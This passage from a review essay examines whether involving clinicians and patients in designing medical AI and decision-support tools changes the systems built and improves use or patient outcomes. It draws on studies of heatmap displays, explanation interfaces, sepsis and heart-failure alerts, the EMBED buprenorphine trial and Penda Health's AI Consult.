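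The German interviews also produced information that no earlier paper could have contained. Six participants mistook the three separate what-if scenarios in the counterfactual table for a sequence over time. One cardiologist noticed that a suggested sodium level would be "incompatible with life", and warned that a scenario in which higher haemoglobin reduced the risk might prompt somebody to give a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong step. Two other cardiologists, each with more than 40 years' experience, had already reviewed the explanations for clinical plausibility. They had approved them as material for discussion, not as treatment advice, but the example suggests one or two experts can't anticipate everything their colleagues will see.

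These results are also limited because participants saw a static display of one patient's results, and the interviewers first briefly explained how to read each format. Without that explanation, the bar chart might have done worse, because some participants did not know what a Shapley value was.

A new group of users may also do a different job. After working through the five cases, the doctors in Brown and colleagues' study rated explanations as more important than before, but the nurses did not. The researchers suspect this is because nurses follow set protocols more closely, which leaves fewer decisions for an explanation to influence. If the sepsis alert goes to a nurse first, research on what doctors want from it could mislead its designers.

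Published research can replace some consultation with clinicians. A team doesn't need a workshop to learn that it should start with a short overview, keep the detail one click away and state which patients' data the model was trained on. But it can't look up how staff on a particular ward fill in their forms or how they will misread a particular table. For that it needs people who know the ward, once before the engineers settle on the data and again when there is a draft to react to. This is a strong case for consulting clinicians at those two points but a weaker one for giving them control, because a developer could listen carefully to everything they say and still make every decision.

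### The argument from fairness

The fairness argument is that clinicians have a claim to a say in how the system works because they have to work with it and answer for what happens when it is wrong. It doesn't depend on their having special knowledge. Suppose the hospital sets the sepsis alert to go off at a predicted risk of 20%. A nurse on the night shift can't change that threshold, but she must respond to every page, and if she dismisses one for a patient who has sepsis, she will have to explain why.

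The Scandinavian union projects made this claim for workers in general, and Norwegian law now partly recognises it. The *Act relating to the working environment, working hours and employment protection, etc.* (2005), in Lovdata's English text, requires employers to keep employees and their elected representatives informed about the systems used to plan and perform their work. It also says that employees and their representatives "shall take part in designing them". The provision does not require that their participation improve the systems.

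Clinicians have to work with some systems more than others. A doctor who can ignore a risk calculator on a website has little reason to complain if nobody consulted her about it. She has more reason if nobody consulted her about an alert that pages her for every patient above a threshold, or about a score that managers use to decide who gets a bed.

Clinicians expect to answer for errors. One doctor Röber and colleagues interviewed distinguished trusting a device from taking responsibility for a decision, and asked how anyone could feel comfortable with that responsibility "when it's not your own thought". In the Dutch suicide project, clinicians feared that a model they couldn't explain would undermine their accountability, because it is easier to justify following an evidence-based protocol than a black box.

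But being accountable for a tool does not obviously give someone a right to help design it. Doctors act on blood tests every day without having helped to design the laboratory analyser, and few feel wronged. Some clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed made this comparison and said they would trust an AI device once it had been tested and approved. A defender of the fairness argument can reply that an analyser only provides a measurement, whereas an alert also changes when staff act and whom they call. That seems right for the sepsis alert, but it is less convincing for software that measures tumour size on a scan, which is much more like an analyser.

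There are other ways to treat clinicians fairly. A hospital could let them override the system without having to justify it each time, or give them a vote on whether to buy it. It could also accept liability for errors that staff make by following the alert in good faith. Each of these would remove part of the grievance without anyone attending a design workshop, but some would remain because the nurse would still spend her nights answering an alert that other people had set up.

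If the argument holds, it calls for more than most projects offer. Choosing between two layouts gives a nurse no say over the threshold, who receives the page or who takes the blame, which are the reasons she has a claim to be involved. The Eindhoven clinicians had more say. When someone proposed letting the algorithm choose which patients should get the suicide questionnaire, the clinical experts refused to let an unfinished tool replace an established one. They suggested that the system instead remind staff to complete a questionnaire if the mood of a patient's daily notes declined and there was no recent one. The team accepted this. The refusal was worth having even if the original proposal would have worked just as well, because the clinicians would have had to defend it after a death.

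The fairness argument may also apply to patients. If having to live with a system's errors gives people a claim to shape it, the 71-year-old woman has a stronger claim than her nurse, because a missed alarm could kill her. A hospital that includes its staff out of fairness needs a further reason to leave out its patients.

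## What does co-design change in the system that gets built?

In published projects, clinicians' comments usually change something, though projects where nothing changed are probably less likely to be published. Teams have reordered screens, rewritten explanations, removed misleading data and moved warnings to a different moment in a visit. One team let doctors choose which problem to work on. It is harder to tell whether the result is better than what the developers would have built alone, because almost nobody builds that version for comparison.

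To see what co-design changed, researchers usually compare a team's first draft with its next one. This is a weak test because second drafts tend to be better no matter who comments on the first, and a draft made to provoke comments isn't the team's best attempt at a finished product.

### The display

A heatmap on a chest X-ray can cover the part of the lung that a radiologist wants to see. In *CHERIE*, Fouad, Hakobyan and colleagues took a draft interface for a system that shows such heatmaps to a one-day workshop in March 2024. About a third of the 30 participants worked in health care, and the others were scientists from fields such as AI and interface design. Four mixed groups discussed the draft, then drew their own screens on paper.

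The participants agreed that the heatmap should have a written explanation beside it. They strongly preferred to see the original X-ray before the AI's diagnosis. Other requests included a slider to fade the heatmap in and out, a dark mode for dim reading rooms, and the blue tones radiologists are used to. Some opposed spoken explanations because clinical settings are already noisy.

Most of these changes would make the screen more comfortable to use. The order of the images could matter more, because a radiologist who sees a red patch first may look mainly there, and the participants wanted to avoid that bias. But Fouad and colleagues had not yet built the requested features, so they could not say whether the new order improved readings. They also analysed notes from mixed groups, which makes it impossible to separate what the clinicians wanted from what the computer scientists wanted.

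### The explanation

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023) got further, completing a full cycle of prototype, experiment and redesign in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*. Their system uses a patient's past diagnoses to predict those at the next hospital visit. The team developed the explanation method without users because they considered that stage too technical. The first interface showed every past diagnosis as a dot on a chart. Blue dots marked diagnoses that had counted towards the prediction, and yellow dots marked diagnoses the patient did not have that would have changed it.

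The researchers then recruited health workers online and analysed the answers of 41, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors. Each participant estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack, saw the AI's suggestion and estimated again. They did this once with the explanation and once, for a similar patient, without it. The researchers measured how far the AI moved people:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's suggestion − first estimate|

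The AI always suggested 100%. With the explanation, the median weight given to its suggestion was 0.33, so a nurse who first estimated 40% would have moved a third of the way to 100%, to about 60%. Without the explanation, the median was 0.12, and the same nurse would have moved only to about 47%.

Participants did not say they trusted the explained version more, and many complained about it. They found the screen crowded and slow to interpret, and the diagnosis codes confusing. Several wanted a plain sentence instead, and many wanted to know how reliable the prediction was.

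The redesigned interface reveals information in steps. A doctor first sees a list of patients with their risks, and can click on a patient to see basic details. The next click brings up a sentence that names the relevant diseases and when the patient had them. The dots appear after that, first the relevant ones and then the full history. The codes appear only when the doctor points at a dot.

The team could not meet the request for information about reliability because the underlying model did not provide it. This is a predictable result of inviting users after choosing the model. The project was also closer to user-centred design than to co-design, because the team alone decided what to do about the survey answers.

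Health workers did not test the result either. Ten team members with no medical background compared the two interfaces against a standard usability checklist and preferred the new one. The new interface is probably easier to read. But the experiment had shown that people could dislike an explanation and still follow it, so a more pleasant version might make them follow the AI more, less or just as much. The AI was also right about every patient in the experiment, so the experiment did not test whether the explanation would draw people towards wrong advice too.

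Even a test in a hospital may include few of the intended users. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 people tried a co-designed prototype for planning nurses' shifts, but only four were registered nurses.

A Swiss project went further and changed the purpose of the explanation. Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for Complementarity*, built a prototype for diagnosing thyroid disease that makes no recommendation. The doctor enters a suspected diagnosis, and the system shows similar cases with that diagnosis, along with counterfactuals. If the doctor suspects an overactive thyroid, for instance, the counterfactuals show what blood values would have pointed to an underactive or a normal one.

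Clinicians can take part in a radical design without being the source of the radical idea. Here, the researchers brought the idea from earlier theoretical work. The radiology staff they interviewed were enthusiastic, partly because they already reasoned this way when they asked colleagues for a second opinion. The head of a hospital endocrinology department then tried the thyroid prototype, in a session that was not meant to evaluate it, and asked for smaller changes in the next version. He wanted TSH, a hormone that doctors measure to check the thyroid, to come straight after age and sex. He also suggested a default of three examples when the doctor expects a normal thyroid and five when disease is likely.

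### The data and the labels

A model's labels are the answers it learns to give, and in some fields only practitioners can supply them. For *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (2020), researchers consulted nine therapists from five rehabilitation centres. Three of the therapists specified which exercises to assess and which components of a patient's performance to judge. One therapist warned that "there is no exact single normality for assessment", so engineers could not have looked up the right answers. Because the therapists made these choices at the start, there were no earlier labels to compare with theirs.

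*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper before-and-after comparison. In its method, an AI agent reads past patients' notes and looks for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness, that predict an outcome. It combines the best questions into a simple score. Clinicians and data scientists then review the score and change the agent's instructions or the data for the next round. The first round uses default instructions, so it gives some idea of what the agent would produce without the reviewers' input.

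The researchers report accuracy as an AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient who has the condition higher than a random patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

A paediatric emergency clinician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists wanted to predict which children with a head injury would turn out to have a brain injury, so that the others could avoid the radiation of a CT scan. They used the notes of 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without. The first round reached an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team, and they then looked at the five questions.

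One question was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness. The answer depends as much on how staff write notes as on the child's condition. Another question was about bleeding in the brain, which doctors normally learn of from the scan, so the model seemed to be relying on the result it was supposed to predict. The team found that many of the children had come from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes. They removed every patient with earlier scan results, which left 304 cases, and required questions to be about the patient rather than the note. After these changes, the AUC fell to 0.90.

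The most important correction therefore lowered the model's measured accuracy. Anyone comparing the two versions on accuracy alone would have picked the first, even though it would have been of little use for a child who had not yet had a scan.

The model was later found to work much better at one of the hospital's two sites (AUC 0.93) than at the other (0.71). Three quarters of the patients came from the first site. When the team weighted the two sites equally, the AUC at the second site rose to 0.80 and the AUC at the first stayed the same.

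In a second project, an anaesthesiologist worked with an analyst and two data scientists on predicting kidney injury after surgery. The default instructions limited the agent to the patient's characteristics, although the type of operation often matters more. Once the team added surgical risks, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. Two clinicians might disagree about what counted as "high-risk surgery", so the team then asked for more precise questions, and the AUC reached 0.73. On patients from a later period, the AUCs for the three rounds were 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. The anaesthesiologist also suspected that patients' home medications would help with prediction, but none of the ten final questions was about them.

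These gains took only one or two hours of review per round, for three or four rounds. But it is hard to tell how much the clinicians contributed to them, because the data scientists proposed some of the changes and the paper often attributes an insight to the whole team. An experienced data scientist might well have noticed the difference between the two sites without a doctor present.

Feng and colleagues compared their kidney model with one built from a list of risk factors that a medical AI tool generated in a single attempt. The list-based model scored 0.70, and 0.67 on the later patients. The list was a substitute for a clinician who names some risk factors and then leaves, so the comparison tests repeated review against one-off advice. To isolate what clinicians add, two teams would need the same data and number of rounds, with clinicians on only one team. The comparison would also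 have to measure more than accuracy, given what happened with the head injuries.

### The place in the workflow

An accurate prediction can be useless if it arrives when nobody can act on it. In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) studied a tool to help primary care clinicians choose antidepressants. Ten clinicians, mostly doctors, each spent half an hour on a video call discussing their work and some rough prototypes. The team then redesigned the tool and showed it to eight clinicians, four of whom had taken part before.

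The first version gave two predictions. The dropout score was the chance that the patient would soon abandon treatment, and the stability score was the chance that they would stay on the same drug for at least three months. A chart showed which items in the patient's record contributed to each score. The tool also rated individual drugs for the patient, using rules that two specialists had written.

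The clinicians said little about how the model worked unless the researchers asked, and talked instead about the consultation. American primary care appointments last about 20 minutes on average, and the clinicians had no time to decide for each patient whether to trust a prediction. They expected to make that decision once, based on clinical trials and their colleagues' experience. One clinician found the items in the chart "a little random" and doubted that they would affect the treatment.

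They also asked what they should do with a score. Some could suggest a response to the dropout score, such as having a colleague phone the patient after two weeks, but others could not. The stability score worried a few, because a patient rated stable might get less attention while suffering from side effects at home.

| First version | Redesign |
| --- | --- |
| Charts of the items behind each score | A link to a page on how researchers had validated the model |
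| A dropout score with no advice attached | Suggested next steps for patients in the riskiest quarter, such as an earlier follow-up or behavioural therapy |
| A search for one drug at a time | A grid that compares drugs side by side, like a table the clinicians already used |
| Drug ratings based only on the medical record | Ratings that change when the clinician adds a symptom or a side effect the patient wants to avoid |

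The second group liked the suggested steps and the adjustable ratings, but they also exposed a mistake in the redesign. The team had just replaced the charts with a page about validation, and the doctors now wanted reasons for the tool's results. One could not see why the example patient had a high dropout risk, since she seemed a "bread and butter, middle-aged, healthy person". Others were puzzled when the tool favoured an older drug that they would rarely prescribe.

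The old charts probably would not have satisfied the clinicians either, since the charts listed correlations and the clinicians were asking about causes. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that a tool should offer an explanation on demand and show where its advice departs from the usual guidelines and why. They would have missed this if they had stopped after one round, because the clinicians at first said they did not need explanations, thinking only of ordinary cases.

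The study collected opinions on an invented patient. It did not test whether clinicians chose better drugs with the second version than with the first, or whether either was better than no tool.

### The purpose

Clinicians rarely get to decide what a tool is for. *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Shulha, 2024) describes a Montreal project that gave them a say in this during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers searched the literature for suitable uses of AI and narrowed them to three: screening for infection by analysing notes from phone consultations or emergency triage, predicting from chest X-rays which patients would need intensive care, and predicting long COVID.

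Seven physicians from different specialties discussed the options in two focus groups. They strongly opposed the screening tool because the notes it relied on could be incomplete or wrong. They also thought long COVID was still too poorly defined to predict. They were more receptive to the X-ray tool because they trusted the images and saw value in a warning that a patient was about to get worse. The team therefore built the X-ray tool.

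The focus groups may have kept the team from building something doctors would have refused to use. But the physicians chose from a list the researchers had created, and every item on it was an AI tool.

Two of the physicians then commented on a draft that put the X-ray and its heatmap in the most prominent position. Both objected that doctors start from the patient's history and condition, so the team reversed the layout. The team also added a switch to turn the heatmap off. The CHERIE participants had similarly wanted to see the X-ray without the AI's marks.

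Five of the original seven tried the working prototype in one-hour interviews. They liked the new order. Showing blood results and vital signs beside the X-ray made the display feel natural to doctors, but it also led several to assume wrongly that the severity score used those data. The score came from the X-ray alone, which was stated in pop-up notes on the screen.

The heatmap raises a similar problem. In the first draft, some patches that raised the score did not look diseased, and the display confused the physicians. The team adjusted the method and hid every patch that lowered the score, along with the least important of the rest. The physicians appreciated the simpler display. But Shulha acknowledges that nobody knew how faithfully it represented the model's reasoning, and physicians could no longer see which patches had lowered the score.

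Meanwhile, the tool's purpose shifted again. Early in the pandemic, hospitals had admitted many patients to intensive care as a precaution, but they had stopped by the time of the interviews. The physicians now thought the tool might help more with planning beds and staff, or with confirming that a patient was safe to send home. The team learned this before finishing the product because it was in regular contact with clinicians. That contact did not include nurses or respiratory therapists, who might have seen other uses.

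What a tool is for depends heavily on who is invited to design it. Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, gave 11 people with heart failure some training in AI, then ran a two-day workshop on a tool to help emergency doctors judge whether a patient could safely go home. The participants worked in two separate groups, and both redesigned it as a tool for patients. They wanted to control how detailed its explanations were, and to get advice they could act on instead of a number. They also wanted it to give no prediction when it could not make a reliable one. A workshop of emergency doctors might have improved the original tool without questioning whether it should be for doctors.

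### When the model comes ready-made

A hospital that buys access to a general-purpose language model has no say in how the vendor trained it. The hospital can still decide what task to give the model, what instructions and examples to put in the prompt, and which documents the model may consult. It also decides what deserves a warning and when the warning appears.

Co-design can shape more of the system when it uses a language model. In an ordinary prediction model, the alarm threshold is a number that engineers usually set. With a language model, much of the threshold can be a written description of what counts as serious, with examples, so a nurse can read it and object to it.

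*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The system, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check clinicians' notes for possible errors. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship.

In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The model was good enough, so Penda redesigned almost everything else. The second version runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal.

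| Design choice | Problem that testing or feedback revealed | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the notes when the patient leaves for the laboratory or pharmacy | The clinician had often explained the plan already and found it awkward to take back | Check whenever the clinician moves on from an important part of the record |
| Show red for gaps in the patient's history | Too many alerts, and obeying them all would have changed note-taking too drastically | A more lenient standard for history, though missing vital signs still trigger red |
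| Show only red pop-ups | Less serious problems never reached the clinician | A yellow bell that the clinician may ignore |
| Show nothing when all is well | Clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way | A green tick |
| Use general medical standards for what to ask | The tool could request tests that the clinics did not have | Prompts that reflect local practice |

Testing before the launch revealed most of these problems. Surveys and online discussions with clinicians then helped correct the prompts during the first month. Penda staff also watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the system's advice arrived too late when so many people used it at once, which the earlier tests had missed. Engineers reworked the code until the system answered in under three seconds on average.

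Korom and colleagues call this co-design with frontline clinicians, but the quality team wrote the original specification, and the paper mostly describes clinicians as testers and sources of feedback. Clinicians did influence when the tool interrupts them and what it treats as serious, which is more influence than they had in most of the projects in the reviews. It is less clear that they shared the decisions.

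The clinicians also had to adapt to the tool. Some used to write their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when a warning could no longer help, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer red warnings unresolved than the system would have recorded for colleagues without it. Penda then appointed peer coaches and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings ranked against their peers', and the rate fell substantially. The design alone had not been enough, and the results don't show how much of the effect came from the design and how much from the coaching.

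Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, also compared having a language model with not having one. Such studies can show whether a tool works, but not whether it works better than a version engineers would have designed alone. Penda's two versions don't show this either. The first ran only when a clinician clicked, while the second checked every visit automatically, so their rates of use measure different things.

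The choice of sources matters more when clinicians use a model to look things up. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that installed Qwen3-235B, a ready-made model, on its own computers and connected it to patients' records, internal and regional clinical documents, and medical literature. Twenty-eight physicians from nine specialties piloted the system before it launched across the hospital. Clinicians sent less feedback after the launch than during the pilot, so a hospital that wants to keep adjusting its prompts and sources can't rely on clinicians to volunteer reports of problems.

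Some problems appear only in real use. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a 15-month project in Austrian nursing homes with 24 care workers and 19 residents. The prototype used a language model to turn recorded conversations between care workers and residents into care notes. The team tested it on four staged conversations and then on 40 real ones. Care workers and residents were involved throughout, but a staged conversation contains nothing that a resident would mind having on record, and certain requirements, including some about privacy and autonomy, emerged only from the real conversations.

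All the notes contained something useful, but they also included errors or irrelevant details, and the model sometimes drew false conclusions from what people had said. Care workers can help decide when to switch the recorder off and who should check the notes. They can also ask for stricter instructions, but if the model still invents things, the remaining choices are to replace it with a better one or stop using it for that task.

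## Are co-designed systems used more, and do patients do better?

Clinicians seem to use a tool more when its designers have worked with them, though the best evidence is one small trial of alerts that did not use AI. There is still no good evidence that co-design helps patients. Most trials compare a tool made with clinicians against no tool, so a good result could come from the tool itself and have little to do with who helped design it.

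### Two alerts for heart failure

Some people with heart failure have a reduced ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Guidelines recommend one of three beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, but many of these patients don't get one. Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, tested two alerts meant to change this at 28 primary care clinics in Colorado. Both alerts followed fixed rules and appeared when a clinician opened the chart of a patient who seemed to need one of the drugs but wasn't taking it.

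Half of the clinics, chosen at random, got an alert built to the specifications of the company that supplied their records system. The other half got an alert that the researchers designed after focus groups with clinicians and patients, then tested in draft with clinicians. The researchers made the design decisions themselves, so the process was closer to user-centred design than to co-design.

The clinicians' input did shape the alert. Trinkley, Kahn and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating the Practical Robust Implementation and Sustainability Model With Best Practices*, report that most clinicians in the group discussions strongly disliked alerts that interrupt them. But when the researchers asked each clinician to draw an ideal alert on paper, many drew one that interrupts, and the team built that kind.

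Over about five months in 2019, the researchers' alert fired 106 times, for 61 patients, and the vendor's fired 59 times, for 26 patients.

| Response | Researchers' alert | Vendor's alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician "adopted" the alert | 66 of 106 (62%) | 17 of 59 (29%) |
| Clinician prescribed a recommended beta-blocker | 15 of 106 (14%) | 0 of 59 (0%) |

The 15 prescriptions came from 14 clinicians, so they weren't concentrated among a few people. Only five of the 21 clinicians who compared the two alerts in interviews preferred the vendor's, although the interviewer had led the design of the researchers' alert. After the trial, the health system kept the researchers' alert in all 28 clinics.

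### Why the better alert was better

The adoption figures are the weaker half of this result. Trinkley and colleagues counted an alert as adopted if the clinician paid attention to it and did something other than dismiss it outright. Only the vendor's alert had a dismiss button. To get rid of the researchers' alert, a clinician had to order a drug or pick a response such as "remind me later", and the easiest option was a click that prepared an order for a beta-blocker. Some of the gap between 62% and 29% may reflect this difference in how the alerts could be closed.

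The prescriptions are stronger evidence because the researchers checked them against patients' charts. The button design still led two clinicians to order the drug by accident. The pharmacy processed both orders, but neither patient collected the medicine, and the researchers did not count these two among the 15.

The alerts also differed in several other ways at once:

| Feature | Researchers' alert | Vendor's alert |
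| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding patients | A diagnosis that states a low ejection fraction, or a heart scan that shows one | A heart failure diagnosis and a heart scan that shows a low ejection fraction |
| Information on screen | Ejection fraction, last three blood pressures and heart rates, reasons for caution | Ejection fraction |
| Ordering the drug | From within the alert, at the usual starting dose | Through a separate screen that also offers other drugs, blood tests, scans and follow-up visits |

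The vendor's rules wrongly skipped some patients on metoprolol tartrate, a beta-blocker that is not one of the three recommended for this condition. They also skipped patients allergic to beta-agonists, such as the albuterol in asthma inhalers, though that allergy is no reason to withhold a beta-blocker. A pharmacist could have caught both mistakes by reading the rules, without any focus groups.

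Much the same is true of the screen. Any clinician considering a beta-blocker needs to know the patient's blood pressure and heart rate, in Colorado or elsewhere. Trinkley and colleagues estimate that 80% of the design decisions needed no local input. If that is roughly right, a vendor could have made most of the improvements by following published advice, and the trial mainly shows that a carefully designed alert does better than a careless one. Consulting clinicians is one way to design carefully, but the trial had no group of clinics using an alert designed just as carefully without them.

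### How far to trust the numbers

The trial was small, and the researchers ended it early when a scheduled check found that the vendor's alert had led to no prescriptions. They had planned to study 784 people over six months. Stopping a trial when its results look most one-sided tends to exaggerate the difference. The true prescription rate for the vendor's alert may be low rather than zero. Even if clinicians prescribed after 5% of these alerts, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no prescriptions in 59 alerts (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

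The researchers also randomised clinics but analysed alerts, as if each alert were an independent event. Clinicians who work together share habits, so 165 alerts from 28 clinics carry less information than 165 alerts from unconnected clinicians. The usual correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of alerts and m is the average number per clinic. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the responses within a clinic are, from 0 (no more alike than responses from different clinics) to 1 (identical). With about six alerts per clinic, a ρ of 0.2 would halve the effective number of alerts. The difference in adoption would still be clear, but the difference in prescriptions would become borderline. A ρ of 0.03 would hardly matter. Trinkley and colleagues had planned to allow for clustering, but changed the analysis because the sample was small and one group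 had no prescriptions.

Counting per alert is also misleading because each alert's design determined which patients triggered it. A fairer count would include every patient with this kind of heart failure at the clinics, whether or not an alert appeared. The researchers' alert led to prescriptions for 15 of 397 such patients, or about 4%, and the vendor's for none of 307. These totals are approximate because the records did not always assign patients to the right clinic. The researchers' alert left most patients' treatment unchanged, and the trial did not test whether anyone lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

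### A tool that few doctors opened

A much larger trial had a more disappointing result. *User centered clinical decision support to implement initiation of buprenorphine* (Melnick, Nath and colleagues, 2022) tested EMBED, a tool for American emergency doctors who treat people with opioid use disorder. Buprenorphine eases withdrawal and cravings and lowers the risk of death, but emergency doctors have been slow to prescribe it. EMBED has a diagnostic checklist, a scale for withdrawal severity and a script for discussing treatment with the patient. It can also fill in the orders, notes, prescription and referral with one click.

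The EMBED team held design sessions and focus groups with emergency physicians to make the tool useful without wasting their time. Patients took no part in designing the study. The tool had no pop-ups, and doctors had to choose to open it.

The trial ran from November 2019 to May 2021 in 21 emergency departments, which the researchers grouped into 18 clusters. Half of the clusters got EMBED.

| Outcome | With EMBED | Usual care |
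| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who started buprenorphine | 347 of 2,787 (12.5%) | 271 of 2,260 (12.0%) |
| Physicians who started it for at least one patient | 151 of 340 (44.4%) | 88 of 259 (34.0%) |

The difference for patients could easily be due to chance. The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between the groups, was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 2.43), so the trial could not rule out a meaningful benefit or harm. The difference for physicians was statistically significant. EMBED may have encouraged some doctors to try buprenorphine once or twice without changing what happened to most patients.

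The EMBED trial missed its target of a nine-point increase partly because doctors rarely opened the tool. They launched it for 261 patients, or 9.4% of those eligible, and 161 of them got buprenorphine. Melnick and colleagues calculate that the trial would have reached its target if doctors had launched EMBED for 34% of patients and kept prescribing at the same rate.

That calculation assumes that opening the tool caused the prescriptions. Doctors who had already decided to prescribe buprenorphine had the most reason to open EMBED, because it does the paperwork. Among patients for whom nobody opened EMBED, about 7% got buprenorphine, compared with 12.0% in departments without the tool. One would expect this if doctors used EMBED largely for prescriptions they would have written anyway.

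The result is not strong evidence against involving physicians, because the trial compared the tool with usual care rather than with a tool that engineers designed alone, which might have done worse. There were also obstacles that no screen could have removed. At the start of the trial, only 29% of the physicians had the waiver that American law then required for prescribing buprenorphine to patients going home.

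For *Implementation strategies to address the determinants of adoption, implementation, and maintenance*, Simpson, Ritger and colleagues (2023) interviewed 28 clinicians from departments that had EMBED. The clinicians talked about whether colleagues regarded prescribing buprenorphine as normal, whether a respected local doctor championed it, and whether they could find somewhere to send patients for further treatment. One described staff who told a patient asking for buprenorphine that "we don't do that", although the department did. The researchers chose only clinicians who had been willing to use the tool, so the interviews provide less evidence about why most doctors never opened it.

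An earlier study of EMBED had been far more encouraging. *Interrupted Time Series of User‐centered Clinical Decision Support Implementation* compared prescribing before and after one emergency department introduced the tool and found that the rate of starting buprenorphine doubled. But more physicians were training to prescribe it during that period. When Melnick and colleagues planned the larger trial, they expected emergency departments to start buprenorphine in no more than 2% of these patients. By the time of the trial, the departments without EMBED had reached 12%. Without a control group, researchers could easily have attributed that rise to the tool.

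Reviews of decision support suggest that this result is fairly ordinary. Trinkley and colleagues' 2020 paper cites research in which 52–66% of tools improved what clinicians did, such as their choice of drug, but only 21–43% improved clinical outcomes. Melnick and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis of 122 trials that found typically small effects on patients. These figures cover decision support tools whether or not they were co-designed.

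When Trinkley and colleagues published their trial, they could cite only retrospective studies on the link between design practices and later success. Those studies suggest that tools work better when their developers follow recognised good practice, including user-centred design. But a hospital that takes the trouble to consult its nurses may also train them better and fix faults sooner, and a retrospective study can't easily separate these causes.

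### What a high usage figure can hide

Reported use of AI tools can be high. *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings* (2025) describes how Google and the health records company MEDITECH introduced an AI search and summary tool at a 40-bed hospital in Wisconsin. The researchers watched 21 staff at work, tested the tool with three users before the launch, surveyed staff before and after, and interviewed four users about six weeks in. Three months after the launch, 163 of the 176 staff with access (93%) had used the tool.

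"Used" here means that a person had opened the tool at least once. Staff ran just over 4,000 searches in that time, or about 25 per user and two a week, which is much less striking than 93%. That could still be useful for a tool that finds old documents, and staff could also read its summaries without searching.

EMBED shows how much these two kinds of measure can differ. Iscoe, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Science Framework to Optimize CDS for Opioid Use Disorder Treatment*, examined its use at three emergency departments in 2023 and 2024, by which time it included an alert. About 58% of eligible staff had used it at least once. But staff engaged with it in only 5% of the visits in which the alert fired, and only 6.5% of the visits with a buprenorphine order involved an order placed through EMBED.

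The Wisconsin staff were also pleased with their tool. Of the 72 who answered the satisfaction question after the launch, 62 were satisfied, and most thought the tool was faster than the old system. Only 19 people answered it both before and after the launch, and the number of them who were satisfied rose from 2 to 15. The old search function may have been so poor that almost any modern replacement would have pleased them.

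Users had little chance to influence the model or the product's purpose because the companies had already built the tool. The researchers involved them mainly in fitting the tool into the hospital and planning the training. Without another hospital for comparison, we can't tell whether staff took to the tool because of this work or because it helped them find things. Google funded the study and employed four of its authors, but the lack of a control group is a bigger weakness.

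### AI Consult and its patients

AI Consult, the error-checking system at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, has been tested much more thoroughly. In early 2025, Penda gave the redesigned version to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. The effect was larger after Penda began coaching its staff.

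The raters saw only the written record. A tool that prompts clinicians to record more will make their notes look better, and a fuller note can make an apparent error seem defensible even if the patient gets the same treatment. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

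*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the later trial in 16 clinics, measured patients' health as its main outcome. The researchers randomised 103 clinicians between April and July 2025 and followed patients for 14 days. A panel of experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

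The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjustment the odds of failure were lower, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The results differ because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One large clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the control group, so the raw totals partly compare one neighbourhood with another. The adjusted figure accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. Its confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which the researchers translate into a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. AI Consult may help a little, but a large benefit over two weeks is unlikely.

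Two weeks may be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reported the case of an infant whose clinician, Njeri, heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. Njeri credited AI Consult with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. A child sent home with that defect might well have seemed fine two weeks later, in which case the trial would not have recorded a failure. One case can't show how often this happens. The researchers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

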